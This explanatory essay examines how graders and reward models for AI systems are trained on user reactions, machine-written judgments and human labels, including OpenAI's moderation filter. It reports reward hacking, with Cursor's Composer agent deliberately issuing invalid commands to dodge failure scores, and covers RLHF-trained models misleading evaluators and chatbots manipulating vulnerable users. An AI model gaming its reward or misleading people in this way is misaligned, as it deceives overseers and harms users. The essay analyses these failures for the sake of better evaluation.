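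Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only its opening, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. In those cases, the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could only teach the model to sound right. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

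Chandna and colleagues, one of whom was also a lead author of the study with simulated users, reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer model, let it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the grader's score rose, so the newer model or the reasoning must account for part of the difference. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human judgments. Wen explained the missing passages by saying that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

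The size of the effect Wen and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to normal training with paid annotators. It may be a better guide to training on user ratings, because people often ask a chatbot about things they can't check, such as a medical symptom or a legal deadline, and a grader trained on their ratings learns their mistakes. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products.

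### Hearts, accepted suggestions and code that stays

Companies have continued to train systems on live reactions, with gains that are real but often smaller than the headline figures suggest. In the Meta experiment on heart reactions, the rate rose 28%, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight had a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. Most of the gains came in role play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, although the paper's abstract emphasizes the gain in hearts.

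Han and colleagues traced the needless farewells to their training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

Coding assistants get a more concrete reaction, because programmers either use the suggested code or don't. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on this choice. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is *p*, showing it earns on average

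0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the suggestion has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor collects reactions to each new version within two hours and uses them for the next training step, so the reactions are always to the current model's suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests was the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and were interrupted by fewer that they didn't want.

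Acceptance rates can also mislead. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, Copilot was originally tuned for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. It reports that a newer model increased this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of that model padded its code with comments because training favored longer suggestions, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

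Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a retrained version every five hours. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. The agent then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be marked down for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

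Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on live users than in a simulation, since people who need working code will complain. That is plausible for programmers, but much less so for someone who asks whether to quit their job and enjoys hearing that the idea is brilliant. All the figures for coding assistants come from the companies that sell them.

### Remedies

Expert judgments can catch faults that users like, and at OpenAI the experts gave the only warning before the release, though it was vague. But Wen and colleagues' results with readers and programmers show that experience alone doesn't protect people from a convincing wrong answer. Experts can also miss a fault that affects few users. If 2% of conversations contain manipulation, somebody who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of it, and would need to read about 150 to reduce that chance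 to 5%. According to Williams and colleagues, paid annotators have the advantage that the model usually has no information about them individually, so it can't tailor its replies to their weaknesses.

Measuring outcomes later gives people time to discover that a pleasing reply was bad. For example, a programmer may delete code an hour after accepting it. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. For chatbots, the usual long-term measure is whether people come back. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. Han and colleagues also warn that outcomes as distant as retention are much harder for a reward model to predict.

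A sycophancy test would probably have helped OpenAI, because its update was sycophantic towards users in general. Such a test would be less useful for catching behavior that targets particular users. Williams and colleagues ran two existing sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on their manipulative chatbots and often found little change from the original model. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed. Adding safety data to the training improved some test scores without making the chatbot less harmful to the users it exploited. To catch targeted behavior, a test therefore has to include conversations like those the system was trained on, including ones with vulnerable users, and somebody has to have thought of the fault first.

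Developers can also cap how strongly they optimize for ratings, as Meta did with its limit on win rates after version 12. A cap reduces the damage, but optimizing for ratings still shifts the system in the same direction. Han and colleagues judged the lower weight on hearts a reasonable compromise, although the share of replies with "bye" still nearly tripled. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would still allow a farewell at the natural end of a conversation.

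User ratings are still worth collecting, partly because they can serve as a test even when they make a poor training target, as hearts did for the versions of Meta's assistant that hadn't trained on them. A team could keep one kind of reaction out of training for this purpose. OpenAI's A/B test could no longer use thumbs-up ratings this way, because the model had trained on them. Ratings also come from the product's intended users, whose priorities may differ from those in an annotator's guidelines. OpenAI still thinks a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback helped expose the sycophancy within three days of the release, after offline tests had missed it.

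## Graders trained on machine-written judgments

A language model can write judgments far more cheaply than people can. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes graders trained on 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, which cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. A contractor who earns $50 an hour and takes one to two minutes per judgment costs roughly 20 to 40 times as much per judgment. Machine-written judgments enter data flywheels because some developers deliberately train on them, and because some people who are paid for their own judgments secretly get them from a chatbot.

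### Training without human preferences

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a grader at Meta without any human preference labels. They started by prompting Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare two answers, write out its reasoning and pick the better one.

The team labelled its training pairs without anyone having to judge the answers. It started with 20,582 reasoning questions that people had asked chatbots. For each one, a second model, Mixtral, wrote an ordinary answer, then made up a slightly different question and answered that. If the user asks how many days there are between two dates, the altered question might ask for the number of working days. A good answer to the altered question should be a bad answer to the original, so the team labelled the ordinary answer as better.

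The judge then compared each pair 15 times. If any of its verdicts matched the label, the team kept one of those verdicts, with its reasoning, for training. Otherwise they dropped the pair. In every round, they fine-tuned the original Llama model on the collected reasoning, so only the training data carried over between rounds. Mixtral wrote the reasoning for the first round, and the judge from the previous round wrote it for each later one.

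The table shows the results in percent. People supplied the labels for the last two columns.

| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 75.4 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

Taking the most common of 32 verdicts raised the RewardBench score to 88.7. The same Llama model scored 85.6 after one round of training on about 10,000 human-annotated examples from HelpSteer2, compared with 83.9 after one round on the synthetic pairs. Repeated rounds on the human labels raised the score to 87.0, and a conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8. The machine-made labels therefore about matched the human ones on this benchmark.

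Accuracy rose by 12.9 points on RewardBench over the five rounds, but only by 5.5 on HelpSteer2 and 1.1 on MT-Bench. Most of the MT-Bench gain came in the first round and could be noise. MT-Bench may have had little room for improvement, since GPT-4 agreed with people only 79.1% of the time. RewardBench proved unreliable for comparing graders with small differences once its harder successor appeared.

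The kind of flaw in the training pairs may explain part of the difference. That flaw, a good answer to the wrong question, is also a common trap in tests of graders, and the largest gain on RewardBench was in its hard chat category, where accuracy rose from 58.9 to 84.2. In the reasoning category, accuracy rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, although all the training questions were reasoning questions. One round of training on human labels raised it to 86.7. The synthetic method can produce labels only for flaws that developers know how to create on purpose. It also drops any pair that the judge gets wrong in all 15 attempts, and human corrections might be most useful on those pairs.

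The loop still depended on people, who wrote the questions. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the starting model must already be reasonably well aligned with human preferences. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes related methods. In one, a model judges its own answers and trains on the best and worst of them. In another, the model also judges its own judgments. The survey finds that many of these methods still start from a model trained under human supervision or use questions and grading formats that people wrote.

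### Contractors who ask a chatbot

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, September 2026) reported that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost the work because they used AI to do it. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, 404 Media reviewed internal documents and interviewed three contractors. Two of the three said that people had been dismissed for using AI, and one of the three said that "tons" of people had been caught. Some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors.

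Some contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge, among other things, whether the replies are sycophantic. OpenAI needs judgments from people who are harder to flatter than its users. If a contractor has a chatbot judge the reply, that chatbot may be sycophantic too.

The project rules describe AI detectors as unreliable and forbid reviewers from using them. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. Repetitive phrasing can suggest that AI wrote a comment, but reviewers have no phrasing to examine when a contractor only chooses between two answers. Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, says its contracts ban AI use and that it removes anyone it catches.

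*New Scientist* reported similar admissions. One worker on the training platform Outlier said he had secretly used AI for his tasks, and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same.

These accounts don't show what share of judgments come from a machine. In a 2023 experiment, researchers estimated that AI had done 33% to 46% of crowdworkers' work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. The workers were writing summaries, and a chatbot saves more effort there than in choosing between two answers, so the figure may be too high for preference labels. But chatbots have become much better since, so the share could also be higher now.

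Another contractor told 404 Media about picking answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. Random choices add label noise, which more data can partly average out. A chatbot's errors, however, tend to follow a pattern, which the grader learns in training.

Companies may also replace human raters openly. In September 2025, *WIRED* reported on GlobalLogic, a contractor that manages the rating of Google's AI products. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using its human raters to train a system to rate answers automatically, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025). GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of these workers, who reviewed and edited the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot. The workers feared they were training their own replacement, according to Deccan Herald's *Over 200 Google staff who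 worked to improve AI system got fired*. An automated rater built this way learns from people at first, but its ratings could then be used to train the next grader.

### A test that shares the grader's errors

When machine-written labels are in the test data as well as the training data, the worse of two graders can score higher. Suppose people label yes-or-no cases with 90% accuracy, but some of them secretly use a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Grader A has learned to copy the chatbot exactly, so it is also right 80% of the time. Grader B is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. By the agreement formula, A matches 74% of honest human labels and B matches 82%. A matches 100% of the chatbot's labels and B matches 74%.

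| Share of test labels from the chatbot | Measured agreement, grader A (80% accurate) | Measured agreement, grader B (90% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| 10% | 76.6% | 81.2% |
| 30% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

Once the chatbot supplies about 24% of the test labels, A, the worse grader, scores higher than B. The team would then replace B with A and record an improvement. Collecting more labels the same way would only make the wrong result more certain.

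Some teams openly use models to label their tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) evaluates judges of computer code on 54 cases. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The paper calls this a real weakness and warns that most of its agreement figures measure agreement with a model. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining verdicts from several prompts.

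### Judges that favor similar models

Using a different model for the test helps only if that model makes different errors. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a judge is related to the model that wrote the training data for the model being judged, in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the same three large models judge the students against each other.

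The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. It compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under both students' teachers. The score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over both students. If a student wins 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other, the average is 50% and that student's score is 24%. A real difference in quality between the students should affect both judges, so it shouldn't produce a high score by itself.

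With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger student. Leakage is therefore common but depends on the models. Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini test with judges less closely related to the teachers.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
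|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

The judges weren't recognising their own students. Asked to identify a student's answers, they did about as well as chance. A small classifier trained for the job could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left recognisable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had a similar effect. (This test used a newer Gemini model as a judge.)

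Most of these experiments concern machine-written answers. In one, the large models only chose between pairs of answers, as a contractor's chatbot would, and training the students on those choices gave a leakage score of 5.2%. A model's choices seem to pass on less of its style than its writing does, although this was tested on only one pair of teachers. When Li and colleagues mixed machine-written answers with human-written ones, leakage rose with the machine-written share, and they found no safe threshold.

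Telling GPT-4 about the bias in a prompt did not reduce its tendency to favor its students. On pairs that people had labelled, its favoritism measured 17.8 without the prompt and 18.3 with it, where 0 means no favoritism. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate held-out set reduced the figure to 7.3.

Even unrelated models can make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. The older measure they build on is

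*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, *k* is 0.5, halfway between independent errors and identical ones. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, and it doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

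Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions provided the measures of similarity and true accuracy. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

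More accurate models deserve higher marks, and they also tend to resemble good judges, so part of the correlation is legitimate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Using one company's model to check labels from another's may therefore be a less independent check than it used to be.

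Machine labels can still teach a model things it doesn't know. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger models gained more when the weaker ones differed more from them. By the same logic, a grader should learn more from a labeller whose mistakes differ from its own.

### Do the errors grow from round to round?

International Business Times Australia links the dismissals to model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse over generations. It notes that the report doesn't show this happening at OpenAI. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that training indiscriminately on such output makes models lose information about the original data, starting with rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on replacing the old data, and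 that the error stays bounded if each generation's output is added to the original data instead.

Errors can accumulate when each grader learns only from the previous grader's scores. Suppose a grader must learn the average score that people would give to some kind of reply. The first grader estimates it from a batch of human scores, with an error variance of *v*. The second learns only from a batch of scores that the first one generates, which adds another *v*. If each later grader learns the same way, the tenth has an error variance of 10*v*.

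Now suppose every grader learns from all the batches so far. The second batch is half the data, so its random error counts half as much and adds only *v*/4 to the variance. The third adds *v*/9, and so on. The total is 1.55*v* after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65*v*.

This protection works for random errors. If the graders also have a consistent bias, so that each new batch scores one point higher than the grader's own estimate, replacing the data each time puts the tenth grader 9 points too high. Keeping all the data puts it 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 1.9 points, too high. This sum has no upper limit, so the estimate keeps drifting upward, though more and more slowly. Preference leakage and the shared errors in Goel and colleagues' study are consistent errors of this kind.

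Keeping old human judgments also helps less when the judged system changes, as it did with Meta's social chatbots.

Graders don't inevitably collapse, because many training loops bring in information from outside the grader. The self-taught judge trained only on verdicts that matched labels made in a separate step, and its RewardBench score rose in all five rounds. A flywheel with dishonest contractors still receives some honest judgments. A more immediate risk for both is that the grader picks up another model's errors in a single round. If the test contains the same errors, this may look like progress.

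### How many human labels a judge can save

A team that trusts only its human labels can still use a machine judge to reduce how many it needs. The judge grades many outputs, people grade a small random sample of them, and the team adjusts the judge's overall pass rate by the difference between the human and judge pass rates on that sample. If the judge passes 82% of all outputs, but in the sample it passes 83% and people pass 90%, the corrected estimate is 82 + 7, or 89%. On average, this removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause.

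Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, even the best unbiased method of this kind needs at least half as many human labels as a team would need without the judge. This holds even with an unlimited number of machine verdicts.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited machine verdicts and the best weighting of the two sources, each human label is worth

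1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. If ρ is 0, the judge adds nothing. Halving the number of human labels requires ρ² = 0.5, or a correlation of about 0.71.

If a judge and the system it grades are each right 90% of the time, each label is worth at most 1.8 for estimating the pass rate. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are good and 100 are bad, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. The best case is that all its mistakes are good outputs marked as bad. The judge then rejects 200 outputs, only half of which are bad, and ρ² is 0.44. In general, if the judge and the system are both right a share *b* of the time, with *b* above one half, each label is worth at most 2*b*, which is less than 2 unless both are perfect.

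The table shows how many human labels would replace 1,000 for a system that is right 90% of the time. The judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs in every row except the third.

| Judge's accuracy | ρ² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.17 | 832 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 610 |
| 90%, all errors are good outputs rejected | 0.44 | 556 |
| 97% | 0.73 | 268 |

A judge much better than the system it grades can therefore save many human labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Choi and colleagues' exam results are even more discouraging, since most of the judges saved no human labels.

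The theorem assumes that each output gets a pass or fail, that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample, and that the method must be unbiased without any other information about the judge's errors. A slightly weaker limit applies when the judge gives graded scores. Teams can save more human labels if they are willing to make stronger assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, for example, builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrects for bias when a judge compares items to find the best ones. With 120 comparisons by a Llama model, this raised the share of the best items found from 0.50 to 0.61, and to 0.82 when the method also chose which comparisons to make. Choosing the comparisons without correcting the bias gave 0.51. But if the assumptions about the judge's errors are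 wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, and a team needs human labels to detect this.

Skipping the human check can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks a system right whenever their answers match. If the system correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show that among several such systems, the most accurate gets the lowest score.

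The limit applies to measurement, so it doesn't rule out training a good grader on machine labels. It matters more as the flywheel improves the system being graded. A judge with 95% accuracy can save many human labels while the system is right 80% of the time, but once the system reaches 95%, the judge can save at most about half. From then on, the judge has to improve along with the system, and confirming that improvement also takes human labels.

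## OpenAI's moderation filter: finding rare cases to label

Human labels are expensive, so a team has to choose which cases people should judge. If the grader is a filter for harmful text, a random sample of traffic is a poor choice because nearly all of it is harmless. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI handled this problem in the filter behind its Moderation API, which developers use to check users' messages and language models' replies.

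The filter detects sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It gives separate scores to three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. OpenAI built it from a small GPT model, replacing the output layer with eight new ones so that it outputs eight probabilities instead of text. The labelling instructions exclude some content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it.

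### Why random samples find so little

Suppose that 1 text in 10,000 belongs to a category. At a minute per text, people who judge 10,000 random texts will work for about 170 hours and find one example on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. Collecting 100 examples would take about a million judgments.

In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% were hateful threats. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would include about four involving self-harm and fewer than two hateful threats.

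### Choosing texts by score

OpenAI therefore used active learning, with the current filter helping to choose which texts people labeled next. Each round started with a large random sample of production traffic, with personal information masked. The filter scored every text, and OpenAI selected texts in three ways.

Some of the texts chosen for labeling are drawn at random from those that score above a threshold for a category. Many of these are harmful, so they supply the missing examples. The others are false alarms, which give the filter examples of harmless text that it scored as harmful. A second group has scores closest to 0.5, where the filter is least certain and a label is most likely to change how it classifies similar texts. The rest are a random sample of all traffic, which keeps part of the training data similar to real use. This sample is also the only reliable source of texts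 that the filter confidently classifies as harmless.

OpenAI then balances the selection across groups of texts, weighting each group by the square root of its size. If the groups were customers, one who sent 10,000 texts would have ten times as many selected as one who sent 100, instead of 100 times as many. People label the selected texts, and OpenAI retrains the filter on the enlarged dataset before starting the next round.

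To test the method, Markov and colleagues trained a filter on 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds. In each round the filter scored 500,000 production texts, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. They then repeated the procedure, selecting the texts at random. The table shows the share of labelled texts in each category.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
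| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

Three rounds give about 6,000 labels, so 0.03% is about two hateful threats in the random sample, and 0.67% is about 40. The largest ratio in the table is therefore the least certain, since one more threat in the random sample would have cut it to about 13. The gain is still clearly large in every category, and 40 examples are far more useful than two.

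Active learning also improved the filter itself more than random selection did in every category, by up to ten times for rare ones according to Markov and colleagues. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's texts that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1, so a tenfold improvement is possible only from a starting score of 0.1 or less.

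A separate experiment shows how much labelled production traffic adds to other training data. The first filter in the table below was trained on about 90,000 public texts, the second also on 69,000 synthetic texts, and the third also on 60,000 labelled production texts.

| Category | Public texts | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
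| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The production texts helped in every category, most of all in self-harm. OpenAI's traffic differed from the public datasets, which contained shorter texts, often from Twitter or Wikipedia.

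These scores come from about 5,500 production texts, and Markov and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. A random sample of that size would contain about five self-harm texts and two hateful threats, too few to measure the filter's accuracy on either category reliably. If they instead used the filter's scores to find more harmful texts, the test would leave out the same failures as the training data and make the filter look more precise than it is in use. For example, a filter that catches 80% of hateful threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of other texts has a precision of 84% when 0.67% of texts are threats, but only 19% when 0.03% are.

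### Wrong labels and misleading words

Agreement with an expert is a poor check on annotators in rare categories, because an annotator who labelled every text harmless would still score almost 100%. OpenAI's auditors therefore checked 10 texts per category that annotators had labelled as harmful and 10 that the filter had scored above 50%. The first group reveals texts wrongly labelled as harmful, and the second reveals harmful texts that annotators missed. The auditors combined precision *P* and recall *R* into the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high. But this audit can't find harmful texts that annotators labelled as harmless and the filter didn't score above 50%.

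OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss disagreements between annotators and auditors, and added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. To find wrong labels already in the dataset, it split the data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. Auditors checked a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the labels in that sample were wrong, people relabelled all the texts where the two differed.

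The filter can learn false patterns even from correct labels. Of the 21 training texts containing "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, so the filter could treat those two words alone as hate. Staff tried to fool each new version before its release and found that the filter gave high hate scores to texts with a "#", probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets. It also sometimes reacted to the word "black" in a sentence about cats.

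Markov and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by deleting words from a text until its score dropped below 0.8. This reduced the average text from 722 characters to 16. They estimate that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The others included stray punctuation and long passages that the filter seemed to have memorized.

To correct the shortcuts, the researchers wrote sentence templates and filled them with either groups of people or objects, so that the same insult was hateful when applied to people and harmless when applied to objects. The 69,000 synthetic texts in the table come from this work. Adding them raised the hate score from 0.417 to 0.551, but the score for graphic violence fell. A much larger set of machine-written texts, labelled only by what the prompt had asked for, made the filter worse.

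### Failures that the filter hides

Active learning finds cases to which the filter already gives a middling or high score. Suppose people start using a new slang term for self-harm, and the filter gives these texts a score of 0.01. That score is too low for the high-score group and too far from 0.5 for the uncertain group, so only the random sample can include them. If the term appears in 1 text in 50,000 and each round has 700 random texts, finding the first one will take about 71 rounds on average. Once people have labelled a few, retraining may raise the scores of similar texts enough for the other two groups to include them.

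The same selection distorts any measurement made on the labelled texts, unless the team weights each text in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, as Choi and colleagues did. In the invented example below, the filter blocks only texts with high scores, and people judge a random sample from each range of scores.

| Filter's score | Texts | Judged | Harmful among judged | Texts each one represents | Estimated harmful texts |
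|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 900 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Low | 990,000 | 4,950 | 2 | 200 | 400 |

People found 442 harmful texts, and the filter had blocked 400 of them, so it seems to catch 90%. After reweighting, it catches 800 of an estimated 1,600, or 50%. The two harmful texts with low scores account for much of the drop, because each represents 200 texts.

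For the same reason, the corrected figure is imprecise. With only two cases found, the number of harmful texts with low scores could plausibly be from about 50 to 1,450, so the filter might catch between 30% and 64% of harmful texts. Narrowing this range requires people to judge many more texts, almost all of them harmless.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 posts flagged by the moderation system of Bluesky, a social network, and 1,000 chosen at random. The system's recall on the flagged posts was necessarily 100%, because it had flagged all of them. On the random posts, its recall was 12%, or about 3 of some 25 unsafe posts. With so few unsafe posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, but it is certainly far below 100%.

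They also labelled 1,000 unflagged posts that closely resembled flagged ones, and judged 34.6% unsafe, compared with 2.7% of the random posts. Searching for near neighbors of known bad cases therefore finds missed ones with much less labelling than random sampling. It can't replace random audits, because it will probably miss failures that don't resemble any that people have already seen.

### Filters that read a written policy

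A filter trained on labels has to infer the rules behind them from examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models that work more like prompted judges. A developer gives the model a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

This makes rare categories less of a problem, because the filter can apply a rule before anyone has found an example. OpenAI recommends the approach when a harm is new or changing, when the rules are too subtle for a small classifier, when there are too few examples, or when speed matters less than a well-explained verdict. The approach still depends on human judgments. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool these models are patterned on, by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts. *AdaGuard* (2026) likewise reports that training a policy-reading model on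 example cases improved it further.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports two kinds of test. In one, the model reads several policies at once and must classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did this for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. This standard is strict, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score only about 47% if its errors were independent.

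The other test used the public dataset OpenAI released with the 2022 paper. The larger model's F1 score was 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for the general model. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) warns that inconsistent labelling in this dataset makes results on it unreliable, so this small difference may not mean much.

OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. It gives no figures for this claim. *Case as Judge* (2026) provides some support. In its tests, a fine-tuned model had a precision of 80–85% across five categories, compared with 48–57% for a model prompted without examples. The paper's own method, which classifies each new case by a vote among 16 similar past cases, reached 85–95%. Such a system can use new judgments without retraining.

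The Bluesky study seems to contradict this result. Llama Guard, Meta's filter, trained on the company's own list of harms, had an F1 score of only 0.14 on the random posts, and 0.24 when it also received Bluesky's policy. A general model from the same family scored 0.44 with that policy. The two results are compatible if human labels help mainly when they follow the same rules and cover the same kind of traffic as the test. OpenAI's experience with public datasets in 2022 suggests this too.

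Majumdar and colleagues also compared a written policy with past moderation decisions as examples in the prompt. The best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples, but the examples made it 2.7 times as expensive to run. Choosing the examples most similar to each post made the models flag too many posts, whereas similar cases worked well in *Case as Judge*, possibly because the harmful examples came from posts Bluesky had flagged, while the safe ones came from verified organizations. The prompts therefore contained few posts that looked harmful but were acceptable.

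Policy-reading models are slow and expensive, so OpenAI often runs small classifiers first. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the classifiers pick out the relevant texts, and Safety Reasoner, a policy-reading model, checks only those. If the classifiers pass on 95% of the harmful texts and Safety Reasoner catches 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. Improving Safety Reasoner can't recover the 5% that the classifiers miss.

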